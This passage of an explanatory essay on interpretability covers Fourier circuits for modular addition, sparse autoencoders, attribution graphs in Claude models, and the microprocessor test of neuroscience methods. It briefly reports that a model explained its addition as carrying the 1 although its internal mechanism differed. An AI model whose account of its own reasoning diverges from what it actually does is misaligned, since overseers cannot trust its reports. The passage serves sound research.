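cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) × cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) × sin(*wc*)

This score is highest, at 1, when *c* is the right answer.

The sum 9 + 5 on a twelve-hour dial shows how this works. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of −1, and 5 is at 150 degrees, with a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of 0.5. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 therefore scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87, or about 1, while 3 scores 0.87 and 8, on the opposite side of the dial, scores −1. The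 method doesn't need to check whether the sum has gone past 12, because angles 360 degrees apart have the same cosine and sine.

With 113 positions, a single wave of frequency 1 would give the right answer a score of 1 and the next number 0.998, which leaves little room for error. The network instead adds up the scores from five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These waves all peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbour about −2.

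The first clue was that activity throughout the network rose and fell at regular intervals as the input numbers increased. Nanda then worked out the network's method, and the team tested it in several ways. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were substantial in the embedding weights, and the later parts of the network used five of them. The weights from the 512 units to the scores reduced to ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, leaving a remainder of under 0.55%.

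The activations fitted too. For 433 of the 512 units, a single-frequency formula accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the unit's activity. When the researchers combined the units' activity according to the ten patterns, the results closely matched cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)), as the identities require.

The researchers then removed individual frequencies from the scores. Removing any one of the five made the loss much worse, while removing any other did no harm. Removing all the others together cut the loss by 70%. When the researchers removed the ten patterns from the units' activity, the network did worse than random guessing. They also replaced the activity of the 433 units with values calculated from their formulas, and the loss rose by only 3%, with no change in accuracy.

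The account is imperfect, since 79 units did not fit the formula well. But the network works better without most of what the account leaves out, so the missing part is unlikely to be important to how the network adds.

Understanding the mechanism also explained grokking, the network's delayed improvement on sums it had not seen in training. The network trained on only 30% of the possible sums. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest until, after about 10,000 passes through the training examples, it fairly suddenly learned to answer nearly all of them. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the network first memorised its examples and then gradually built the circular method, well before its performance on new sums improved. Part of the training procedure shrinks unnecessary weights, and the sudden improvement came when this removed the memorised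 answers.

Some evidence suggests that other networks arrive at similar methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a network that does modular addition with pictures of numbers. Zhong and colleagues, however, proposed a different method for some transformers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on the work of Nanda and colleagues, points out that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition. Researchers who study larger networks can't assume they will find such tidy mathematics. Nanda and colleagues warn that their analysis took much manual work on a simple task that the network solved with a single circuit.

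### When one unit represents several things

Most units in the small network each used only one frequency. In larger networks, a unit often responds to unrelated things, and researchers call such units polysemantic. Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They checked whether it was detecting some subtle property they shared and concluded that it was not.

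A likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature across several units. For example, if a network has two units to represent three features, it can give the features directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A later unit can detect a feature by multiplying each unit's value by the corresponding number in that feature's direction, adding the results and replacing a negative total with zero. If only the first feature is present, the two units' values are (1, 0). The totals for the three features are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0, so only the first feature registers. If the first two features are present, the values add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each of those features registers at half strength. The network can therefore represent the extra feature with little error, provided that the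 features rarely occur together.

But anyone who studied only the first of the two numbers would find that it changed with all three features and would struggle to say what it meant. In Olah's terms, each variable is spread over several memory locations that also hold parts of other variables.

Researchers try to separate the features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, which they train to take in the first network's activations and rebuild them from a much larger set of units, using only a few of those units at a time. Its loss has two parts:

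loss = (error in the rebuilt activations)² + λ × (total activity of the new units)

The constant λ sets how heavily the training penalises activity. Without the penalty, the second network could rebuild the activations from any mixture of units. The penalty favours units that are each useful on their own in a limited range of cases, and these often match concepts that people recognise. Researchers treat the new units as the features and usually label each one by reading the text that activates it most strongly.

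In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a related tool called a transcoder. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the same activations that it takes in. Researchers can therefore put a transcoder in the layer's place and study how one feature affects another. In the paper's version, a feature in one layer can also contribute directly to the output of every later layer.

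The substitute is far from exact. In a small 18-layer language model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the ordinary layers with their largest transcoder and left attention unchanged. They tested the altered model on passages that were harder than average, because they had left out those on which the original was very confident. Its most likely next word matched the original's only half the time.

### Tracing one answer through a language model

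Ameisen and colleagues study one piece of text at a time, adding a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original layer's and holding attention fixed at the pattern it had in the original model. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that text, but they point out that this doesn't prove it computes that output in the same way.

They use this version to draw an attribution graph, which shows how the active features contributed to the answer. The nodes are features, the words of the text, the corrections and the possible outputs. The strength of the arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* is

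*A* = *a* × *w*

where *a* is the activation of *s*, and *w* is the effective weight from *s* to *t* on this text. If *s* has an activation of 2 and the weight is 0.3, then *s* contributes 0.6 to the input of *t*. The arrows arriving at a feature add up to its total input.

A full graph for even a short text can contain millions of arrows. A program removes the less influential parts, typically leaving a tenth of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains about a fifth less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes usually remain, so the researchers also group features with similar meanings by hand.

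Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In their introductory example, the model correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have picked up a direct association between Dallas and Austin from its training text. Researchers can't tell which from the answer alone.

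The attribution graph suggested that the model reached "Austin" by two routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "say a capital" to promote the answer "Austin". There was also a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues note that biologists often find a direct route alongside an indirect one with the same effect, and call this arrangement a coherent feed-forward loop.

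After settling on their labels, they tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active but the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features instead, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

In the most convincing test, the researchers found the features for California by running the model on the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. They then went back to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, even though the sentence still mentioned Dallas. This is difficult to explain unless the model was using a separate representation of the state. The effects on other features are weaker evidence, because the method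 of intervention guarantees that some of them will match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mostly on changes in the model's output.

Features for possible rhyming words, such as "rabbit", were often active before the model began the second line of a couplet, and changing them altered how it wrote the whole line. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. They had expected the model to write one word at a time and find a rhyme only at the end of the line.

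The model's method for ordinary addition was also very different from the small network's clock-like method. To add 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table of one-digit sums, and combining the two gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school, so its explanation did not reveal the mechanism.

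The same feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active outside arithmetic problems. In one case, the model had to predict the publication year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed to 1998. The feature's causal role is thus to add certain digits, in arithmetic problems or anywhere else. Someone who had studied it only in citations might have thought it was related to dates.

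Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts (texts given to the model) they tried. Even in those cases, they say, they captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The researchers themselves judged which explanations were satisfying, and checking whether those explanations are correct requires cases with a known answer.

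Some of the failures come from attention, which the method holds fixed and so can't explain. For instance, when the model had to name the opposite of "small", the features for "opposite" had an important effect by changing what the model attended to, which the graph could not show. The researchers also warn that the method would quite likely miss a computation that mattered for safety, so finding nothing suspicious in a model would be only slight evidence that it was safe.

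### A hypothesis from neuroscience

Lindsey and colleagues tried to make as few assumptions as possible at the outset, whereas more recent work at Anthropic started from a theory about the brain. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processes that run in parallel, mostly outside awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible, meaning available for speech and deliberate reasoning, when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can use. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models contain anything similar, without taking a position on whether the models have experiences.

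They started by looking for representations that a model could put into words, using what they call a Jacobian lens. Suppose that someone nudges the activations at one layer very slightly. Calculus can show how this would change the activations at the final layer, from which the model chooses its next word. For each layer, the researchers averaged this effect over later positions in the text and over a thousand pieces of text:

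*J* = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

*J* and the weights that turn final activations into words together give each word in the model's vocabulary its own direction. When the activations point strongly along that direction, the model is disposed to output the word at some point, though not necessarily next. *J* is averaged over many texts because a single text would mix this general disposition with effects specific to that text.

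For example, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 similar problems with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

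The researchers defined these directions by their effect on the model's words, so, as expected, the directions affect what it says. But only some tasks depend on them. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must have used some other information about the language.

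When the researchers suppressed the most active of these directions across many layers, the model judged the sentiment of a text and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on problems with an unstated middle step fell to nearly zero. This is roughly what the theory predicts, since it holds that routine processes can run without the workspace. With the directions suppressed, the model did better on mathematics problems if it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

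The workspace is also small. About 25 of these directions are typically active at once, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. The workspace occupies only the middle layers, from about a third of the way through the model to shortly before the output.

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the model has the architecture that the theory ascribes to the brain. The brain's workspace sends information back to specialised processes through loops, while the model passes information forward through its layers once for each word. The researchers also found no clearly separate specialised processes. Representations compete for a place to some extent, but it is unclear whether this resembles the sudden, all-or-nothing activity that the theory describes in the brain. Their tool also misses any concept that the model's vocabulary cannot express in a single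 unit of text. The evidence therefore supports a similarity in function, in the sense of causal role, much more than a similarity in mechanism.

Anthropic invited commentary from the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who had developed the neuronal version of global workspace theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux. Their commentary is only partly independent, although Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the invited responses as independent perspectives. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that they exchanged several rounds of comments with one of the researchers during the work, and that the report changed partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* provides a limited outside check by reproducing a small example of the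 technique on an openly available model.

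## What happened when neuroscience's methods were tried on a microprocessor?

The idea of testing biologists' methods on a machine goes back to a humorous essay, Yuri Lazebnik's *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on it, yet models that had once seemed complete were failing. A colleague said he had seen the same thing happen in every field he had watched, so Lazebnik suspected a flaw in how biologists approach problems. His school mathematics teacher had advised him to test an approach on a problem with a known solution, so he chose a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components.

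### Lazebnik's radio

Lazebnik imagined biologists who know only that a radio is supposed to play music. They buy a large supply of identical working radios, open them, and sort the parts into families by shape and colour. They remove parts one at a time, or fire metal particles at the radios from close range, and see which damage causes which fault. A lucky researcher finds a wire without which the music stops. The wire is the only link between the rest of the radio and a long, extendable metal object, which the researcher names the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory finds that some radios don't need this object but do need one made of graphite, the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which object a radio needs.

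An engineer would presumably recognise two antennas for different wavebands and the switch that selects between them. The biologists' experimental results are all correct, but they don't explain what an antenna does.

Eventually the biologists have a catalogue of every part, every connection and the effect of removing each part. With it they could repair a radio in which one part had visibly burnt out, but not one in which several adjustable parts were out of tune, because those parts would look the same and be connected the same way as before. Lazebnik pointed out that all living cells have adjustable parts too.

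Lazebnik thought engineers could repair the radio because they have a better language than biologists do. A circuit diagram follows fixed rules, so any trained engineer reads it the same way and can spot familiar modules, such as an amplifier. It also gives quantities, such as each capacitor's capacitance, so the engineer can calculate what the circuit will do. Biologists tended to draw a favourite protein in the middle of a page and connect it to everything else with arrows, which seldom led to a clear prediction. Lazebnik rejected the objection that cells are too complex for engineers' methods, arguing that an approach that works badly on a simple system is unlikely to work better on a complex one.

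Lazebnik's complaint was too sweeping even in 2002, since Barkai and Leibler had already described bacterial chemotaxis with equations and Alon and colleagues had tested their predictions. He also only imagined his experiments, so his essay could not show that biologists' methods would fail. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, applied the thought experiment to neuroscientists studying a computer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, then ran such experiments on a microprocessor.

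Jonas's *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* explains the motivation for trying neuroscience's methods on a microprocessor. Neuroscientists could not test whether their analysis methods would work on very large brain recordings because nobody had made any yet, and without that test they could not tell whether the recordings would be worth making. A microprocessor could provide as much data as they wanted, and its workings were already known, so they could check the methods' results.

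### The chip and its wiring map

The chip was the MOS 6502, which MOS Technology introduced in 1975 with 56 documented instructions, according to masswerk's *6502 "Illegal" Opcodes Demystified*. The Apple I and the Commodore 64 used it, and Atari's VCS games console used a nearly identical version, the 6507.

The chip's makers laid it out by hand on drafting boards, and *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World* reports that the paper designs are long gone. Three enthusiasts, in a project called Visual6502, recovered the circuit from the chips themselves. *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action* (James, Silverman and Silverman, 2010) describes how they photographed the chip's surface through a microscope, stripped away the upper layers and photographed what was underneath. They traced the regions in each layer as polygons, then used simple rules about how the layers overlap to derive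 the netlist, a list of every transistor and what it connects to. They made eight errors in tracing more than 20,000 components and corrected each as they went. Visual6502 estimates that this took Greg James six weeks of his spare time, while the simulation software took the other two many months.

The netlist contains 3,510 transistors that act as switches. The team inferred another 1,018, which hold wires at a high voltage by default, because it could not photograph the layer that shows them. Jonas and Kording call the netlist a full connectome. With it, they could simulate the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor accurately enough to run commercial games. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

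Jonas and Kording treated the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as three behaviours of one animal. They considered *Asteroids* too, but chose the three that reliably produced pictures. They simulated ten seconds of each game, or more than 250 frames. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and no one had reconstructed the hardware for the joystick.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a processor is very different from a brain, but think many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. It has only one type of transistor, while a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It behaves identically every time, and the experimenter can record or change anything. It is also tiny, with only 3,510 transistors. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), which applies the lesson of the test to current AI, compares this with GPT-3, a 2020 language model with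 roughly 175 billion parameters, about 50 million times as many.

### What would count as understanding it

Jonas and Kording considered several standards for judging the results. Lazebnik's standard was whether someone could repair a broken system. A stricter one was whether someone could replace a part with a synthetic substitute, which requires knowing exactly how the part's outputs depend on its inputs. They also discussed Marr's computational, algorithmic and implementation levels. They settled on whether the results explain how small circuit elements together produce computation. Computer science students learn this about processors, so we know what a good answer looks like.

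The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. Suppose the instruction is to add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores that hold one byte each. The decoder sends signals that connect the registers to the arithmetic logic unit, which adds the numbers and puts the result in a register. A later instruction may copy the result to memory.

Each of these modules has its own explanation. The arithmetic logic unit contains an adder made of one-bit adders, each of which takes two binary digits and a carry, and produces one digit and a new carry. To add 3 and 1, which are 011 and 001 in binary, the rightmost one-bit adder receives 1 and 1, outputs 0 and carries 1. The next receives 1, 0 and the carry, and also outputs 0 and carries 1. The third receives 0, 0 and the carry, and outputs 1. The result is 100, which is 4. The one-bit adders consist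 of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors.

This explanation mostly concerns modules such as registers and adders rather than individual transistors, much as a neuroscientist might discuss the hippocampus instead of single neurons. Jonas and Kording (2016), in a preprint of *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, say they know these modules are meaningful because the chip's designers said so, a source of confirmation that neuroscientists don't have.

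### Sorting transistors by their wiring

Jonas and Kording began with the connectome. They used an algorithm that groups units with similar patterns of connection, taking into account how far apart the units are. They had introduced it two years earlier in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (Jonas and Kording, 2015), where they applied it to 950 cells from a mouse's retina. The resulting groups were close to the broad cell types that anatomists recognise.

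In the same 2015 paper, Jonas and Kording applied the method to the part of the 6502 that contains the X, Y and S registers. One group of transistors stored digital states in time with the chip's clock. Two other groups mostly served as inverters, which turn a high signal into a low one and vice versa. Another group controlled whether the registers took data from a shared set of wires or put data onto it. They presented this as a success because computer architects would recognise the groups.

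In 2017 Jonas and Kording called the same grouping of transistors superficially impressive, but said it came nowhere near an understanding of the processor. The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups reflect a mixture of local and more distant wiring. A neuroscientist who found such groups in a brain might conclude that they were different types of cell. Jonas and Kording also needed schematics to tell what each group did.

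Both assessments are reasonable, because the algorithm found real patterns but no explanation for them. Brown had written that an engineer who traces a radio's components and draws the circuit diagram understands the radio. Jonas and Kording had the equivalent of that diagram for the 6502 and could reproduce everything the chip did, but they needed to know computer architecture to make sense of it.

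### Disabling one transistor at a time

Neuroscientists have long studied brain damage to find out which regions an ability depends on. Interpretability researchers call the same kind of experiment ablation. Jonas and Kording could disable each transistor on the chip separately, which is only starting to be possible with neurons in simple animals.

The researchers forced each transistor on and left it on, although "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes this as removing transistors, and Neuro4ML, a university course that teaches the study, describes it as silencing them. They counted a game as failed if the system never drew the first frame, and ignored anything that happened after that frame.

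| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) For nearly nine-tenths of the transistors, the lesion stopped either every game or none, so its effect did not differ between the behaviours.

The 186 transistors that each stopped only one game when disabled are the easiest to misinterpret. No transistor in the 6502 is specialised for a game, because the chip's designers made it to run any program. Jonas and Kording suggest, with some irony, that there might be a "Donkey Kong transistor". A neuroscientist might well name a brain region after a task in the same way, if an animal needed the region for that task but not for two others.

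A simplified example shows how the mistake could arise. The 6502's decoder recognises instructions. NESdev Wiki's *6507 Decode ROM* describes it as an orderly layout of NOR gates. A NOR gate's output is high only when every input is low. *The Group Decode ROM* (2023) describes such a gate in another processor, the Intel 8086. A wire is high by default and goes low if any of several transistors turns on and connects it to ground.

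Suppose that instructions had three binary digits instead of eight, and that 101 told the chip to rotate the digits of a number. The wire for this instruction would need three transistors:

- The first turns on if the first digit is 0.
- The second turns on if the middle digit is 1.
- The third turns on if the last digit is 0.

When the instruction is 101, all three stay off, the wire stays high, and the chip rotates the number. Any other instruction turns on at least one of them, which pulls the wire low.

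Suppose an experimenter forces the second transistor on. The wire is always low, so the chip can never rotate a number. If *Donkey Kong* uses this instruction before its first frame and the other games don't, only *Donkey Kong* fails. The transistor's function is to check one digit of an instruction, and it would do the same if the chip were running a spreadsheet, even though *Donkey Kong* can't start unless the transistor works. *Space Invaders* might need the instruction a moment after its first frame, which the experiment would miss.

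The result also depends on how the experimenter disables the transistor. If it were stuck off instead, the wire would be high for both 101 and 111, so the chip would also rotate numbers when it received 111. *Donkey Kong* would start normally if it didn't use 111 before then. If *Pitfall* did, it would probably fail, and the same transistor would look like a "Pitfall transistor".

Jonas and Kording think that lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation, such as one piece of arithmetic. If a lesion then stopped that operation, they could have connected the two more easily. They note that neuroscientists have the same difficulty, since behaviours that use only one capacity of the brain are very hard to find. Lesioning a larger part, such as the console's graphics chip, might show roughly where a function is located, but they regard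 that as only an early step towards understanding.

### Transistors that seem to respond to brightness

Neuroscientists often record a neuron's activity and plot how its firing rate changes with some property of what an animal sees or does. This plot is called a tuning curve. For example, the tuning curve of a neuron in the visual system might peak when the animal sees a vertical line.

To do the same with the chip, Jonas and Kording treated each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike, the brief electrical pulse a neuron produces when it fires. They counted each transistor's spikes over 100 time steps and compared the count with the brightness of the pixel the game most recently sent to the screen. They used *Space Invaders* because its pixels covered the range of brightness most evenly.

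A few transistors showed strong tuning. Some responded most at one brightness level, while others had more complicated curves. Jonas and Kording display five strongly tuned transistors, and they know that none is directly related to the pixel's brightness. They think the tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game.

For instance, a game might fill the screen with bright pixels while it sets up its scores and dark ones afterwards. A transistor that helps set up the scores would then switch more often when the pixels were bright, even though it had no role in drawing them. Collecting more of the same recordings would only confirm the correlation. Neuroscientists have the same problem, because a neuron can appear tuned to something whether it calculates that thing, contributes to the calculation or receives the result.

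### Weak correlations and strong coordination

Jonas and Kording also looked for patterns across several transistors at once. They chose 64 whose activity was close to the average and recorded which of them spiked together during the first tenth of a second of *Space Invaders*. Neuroscientists call each such combination a spike word.

The transistors were coordinated, even though most pairs were only very weakly correlated. Jonas and Kording shuffled the data in a way that would have made no difference if the transistors were independent, and the number of spikes per word changed markedly.

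The two results are compatible because a group of 64 contains 2,016 pairs, and many small correlations add up. If *N* transistors are equally active and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the variance of the total number of spikes is larger than it would be for independent transistors by a factor of

1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*

With 64 transistors and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is 1 + 63 × 0.02 = 2.26. The total therefore varies more than twice as much as independence would predict, even though anyone who looked at a single pair would hardly notice a connection. (The value 0.02 is only for illustration.)

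Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise correlations and strong overall coordination in groups of neurons, and they often assume it offers insight into how neurons interact. Transistors interact very simply, yet they produced very similar statistics. The similarity therefore can't show that neurons and transistors are doing similar things, or what either is doing.

### Rhythms and arrows between regions

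Many recordings of the brain don't distinguish individual neurons. An electrode can measure the combined activity of the neurons around it, known as the local field potential, and brain scanners average over even larger regions. Jonas and Kording imitated this by adding up the switching of transistors in each of several regions of the chip while it ran *Donkey Kong*. They gave more weight to transistors near the region's centre and smoothed the result over time.

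The signals looked quite like a brain's. Each region had its own rhythms, and the strength of the signal at different frequencies roughly followed a power law, as it often does in brains. Some neuroscientists see a power law as strong evidence of self-organised criticality, in which a system keeps itself close to a tipping point. Jonas and Kording find it very hard to believe that a processor does this. They had expected the chip's activity to be concentrated at far fewer frequencies. The rhythms probably reflected operations that the chip repeated, but they were a by-product of its computation and little could be learned from them about how information flowed.

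The researchers then tried to infer which regions influenced which, using a method called Granger causality. To test whether region *X* influences region *Y*, the method predicts *Y*'s activity from its own past and then from the pasts of both regions:

*Y*(*t*) = *a*₁*Y*(*t* − 1) + … + *a*₂₀*Y*(*t* − 20) + error

*Y*(*t*) = *c*₁*Y*(*t* − 1) + … + *c*₂₀*Y*(*t* − 20) + *b*₁*X*(*t* − 1) + … + *b*₂₀*X*(*t* − 20) + error

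If the second equation predicts *Y* noticeably better, *X* is said to Granger-cause *Y*. Jonas and Kording looked back 20 time steps and used a version of the test that also accounts for the activity of the other regions.

The researchers compared five regions of the microprocessor. Two were parts of the instruction decoder, and the others contained registers, the accumulator (a register that holds the results of arithmetic) and the status bits (which record facts such as whether the last result was zero). The method correctly found that the decoder influences the status bits and that the registers influence the accumulator. But in *Donkey Kong* it also found communication between the two parts of the decoder, which work independently. In *Pitfall* it found no influence of the accumulator on the registers, although the accumulator does affect them.

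The analysis can show a false connection when two regions respond to the same signal and one responds slightly later, because the earlier region's activity then helps predict the later one's. It can also miss a real connection that the program rarely uses during the recording. Either could have happened here. A more serious problem for neuroscientists is that the correct and incorrect arrows look the same. Jonas and Kording could tell them apart only because they already knew how the chip worked. Even an accurate diagram of five regions would not explain how any of them computes.

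### Six components for the whole chip

For their last analysis, Jonas and Kording used the activity of all 3,510 transistors at once. Neuroscientists who record very large numbers of neurons usually look for a few underlying signals that account for most of the activity. One method is non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates the activity of transistor *i* at time *t* as

*w*ᵢ₁ × *h*₁(*t*) + *w*ᵢ₂ × *h*₂(*t*) + … + *w*ᵢ₆ × *h*₆(*t*)

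Here the components *h*₁ to *h*₆ are patterns of activity over time that all the transistors share. The numbers *w*ᵢ₁ to *w*ᵢ₆ give how strongly transistor *i* follows each component. None of these numbers can be negative. For 100,000 time steps, the method replaces 351 million measurements with about 620,000 numbers, chosen to minimize the total squared error.

Jonas and Kording applied it to *Space Invaders* and compared each component with 25 internal processor signals whose purpose they knew. The 6502's two-phase clock produces two alternating signals that keep the chip's operations in step, and two components each closely followed one of these signals. Another component followed the read-write signal, which indicates whether the processor is reading from memory or writing to it.

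This was probably the most successful analysis, because the clock and read-write signals are important to how the chip works. But the researchers chose six components because that number gave the most interpretable results, and they reported the clearest of the 150 possible matches. They also needed a list of the chip's signals to identify what the components represented.

Neuroscientists often take such matches as evidence that the brain uses the signal. The processor does use its clock, but the clock only determines when each step happens, not what the step is. Likewise, the read-write signal does not show what the processor is reading or why. Jonas and Kording add in their preprint that these signals affect so much of the chip that much cruder recordings would probably have revealed them too. Recording every transistor may therefore have helped little in finding them.

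They also mention some limits of this analysis. The recordings covered only the start of each game, so they missed much of what the processor can do. The method adds components together, while transistors often combine signals in more complicated ways. It also produces a flat list of components, although the processor is organised as a hierarchy.

### What the researchers concluded

The methods found groups of transistors with a common role, some real causal connections and the chip's clock. None of them revealed the cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions, or showed how transistors form gates and gates form adders. Jonas and Kording conclude that the analyses revealed interesting structure but fell well short of a satisfying understanding. *The Giant Hippocampus* summarises the test by saying that the methods failed, which is too simple.

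Jonas and Kording had all the data they could want about the chip and still could not explain how it worked, although many neuroscientists believed that their own main problem was a lack of data. They therefore argue that neuroscientists should try new methods on processors before trusting them on brains. They admit that one should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains, but see little reason to expect the methods they tested to work better on a brain.

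Jonas and Kording blame current approaches rather than neuroscientists' abilities, and suggest several improvements. Experimenters could control exactly which code the processor runs during a lesion. New methods of analysis could search for a hierarchy or combine data from several processors. Better theories would also help. For example, researchers who suspected that a processor had an adder could look for one. They would need to understand binary numbers and to isolate part of the chip, much as physiologists keep a slice of brain alive in a dish. They could then feed pairs of numbers into that part and check whether it outputs their sums.

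## Does the microprocessor test show that the methods are at fault?

The step from a chip to a brain needs an argument as well as results. Written out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Several popular methods in neuroscience did not give a satisfying understanding of the 6502, even with complete data.
2. A brain is no easier than the 6502 in any way that would help these methods.
3. These methods are therefore unlikely to give a satisfying understanding of the brain, however much data neuroscientists collect.

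Jonas and Kording conclude cautiously that current approaches "may fall short", but they also ask how anyone could expect methods that can't deal with a simple processor to work on the brain.

Neuroscientists disagreed from the start about what the microprocessor test showed. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, when Jonas presented the work at an MIT workshop, some of the audience said they had had the same idea ten years earlier, and others accused him of attacking a straw man. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory thought the study expressed what most thoughtful people in the field believed but had not said aloud. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison between brains and chips provocative but misleading.

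### Did the methods get a fair trial?

One complaint is that the test measured behaviour too coarsely, since it counted a lesion as harmful only if a game never drew its first frame. In a 2017 reply to Jonas and Kording, the blog SelfAwarePatterns compares this to damaging a person's brain and then checking only whether the person can still play *Donkey Kong*. According to the reply, looking for losses in the chip's general computing abilities would have been more relevant.

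Jonas and Kording largely accept the point, but reply that neuroscientists can rarely isolate a single computation either. This is only a partial defence, because good experimenters at least look for tasks that come close to isolating one, while Jonas and Kording used three complete video games, which don't come close.

Arithmetic would have been a better task. Suppose the chip only adds small numbers. In binary, 1 + 2 is 01 + 10, which requires no carry, while 1 + 1 is 01 + 01, which requires one. If a lesion leaves the carry from the rightmost column stuck at 0, the chip still gets 3 for 1 + 2 but gets 0 for 1 + 1. This pattern would be good evidence that the damaged transistor helps with carrying. But only someone who already suspected that the chip adds in binary would think to compare those two sums.

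Another complaint is that Jonas and Kording used the methods naively. They use that word themselves and describe their tools as classic ones that graduate students learn. The Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, a rehabilitation hospital, notes in its summary of the study that Jonas and Kording did not try every method neuroscientists have.

In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster points out that Jonas and Kording did not stimulate small parts of the microprocessor directly and watch how other parts responded. He describes an experiment in which Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues did this with zebrafish larvae, which swim to hold their position when moving stripes beneath them give the impression of a current. The experimenters recorded nearly all the neurons in the brain during this task and destroyed small groups of them with a laser. They also stimulated small groups directly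 to see which other neurons responded.

Benster imagines an experimenter studying a chip from its smallest parts up. The experimenter would vary the voltages on a single transistor until its behaviour was clear, do the same with a handful of transistors and recognise a logic gate, then study a small circuit such as an adder. With the wiring diagram, the experimenter could combine these findings into a description that an electrical engineer would accept.

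This might well work on the 6502, which is a good reason to doubt that neuroscience's methods had to fail there. It would work best if the experimenter picked transistors that belong together. Testing half of an adder along with part of a register would produce an accurate table of inputs and outputs that made little sense. Benster recognises that this is the problem with brains, because nobody knows what a brain's modules are or whether they form a hierarchy.

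The straw man accusation is also partly fair. Scientists normally use one result to design the next experiment, but the analyses in this study are mostly independent of each other. Jonas and Kording did no follow-up experiments, though they agree that the results of their last analysis should guide new ones. They therefore showed that these methods don't produce an explanation when researchers apply each one once, without a hypothesis. A longer investigation with the same methods might have done better.

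### Is a block diagram the right standard?

Whether the methods failed also depends on what they were supposed to find. Jonas and Kording judged them against the hierarchy of modules that engineers use to explain a processor. Every module of the 6502 has a name, a known location and a known relation between its inputs and outputs. Brain regions are mostly anatomical divisions whose boundaries specialists dispute, and in general nobody knows how a region's outputs depend on its inputs.

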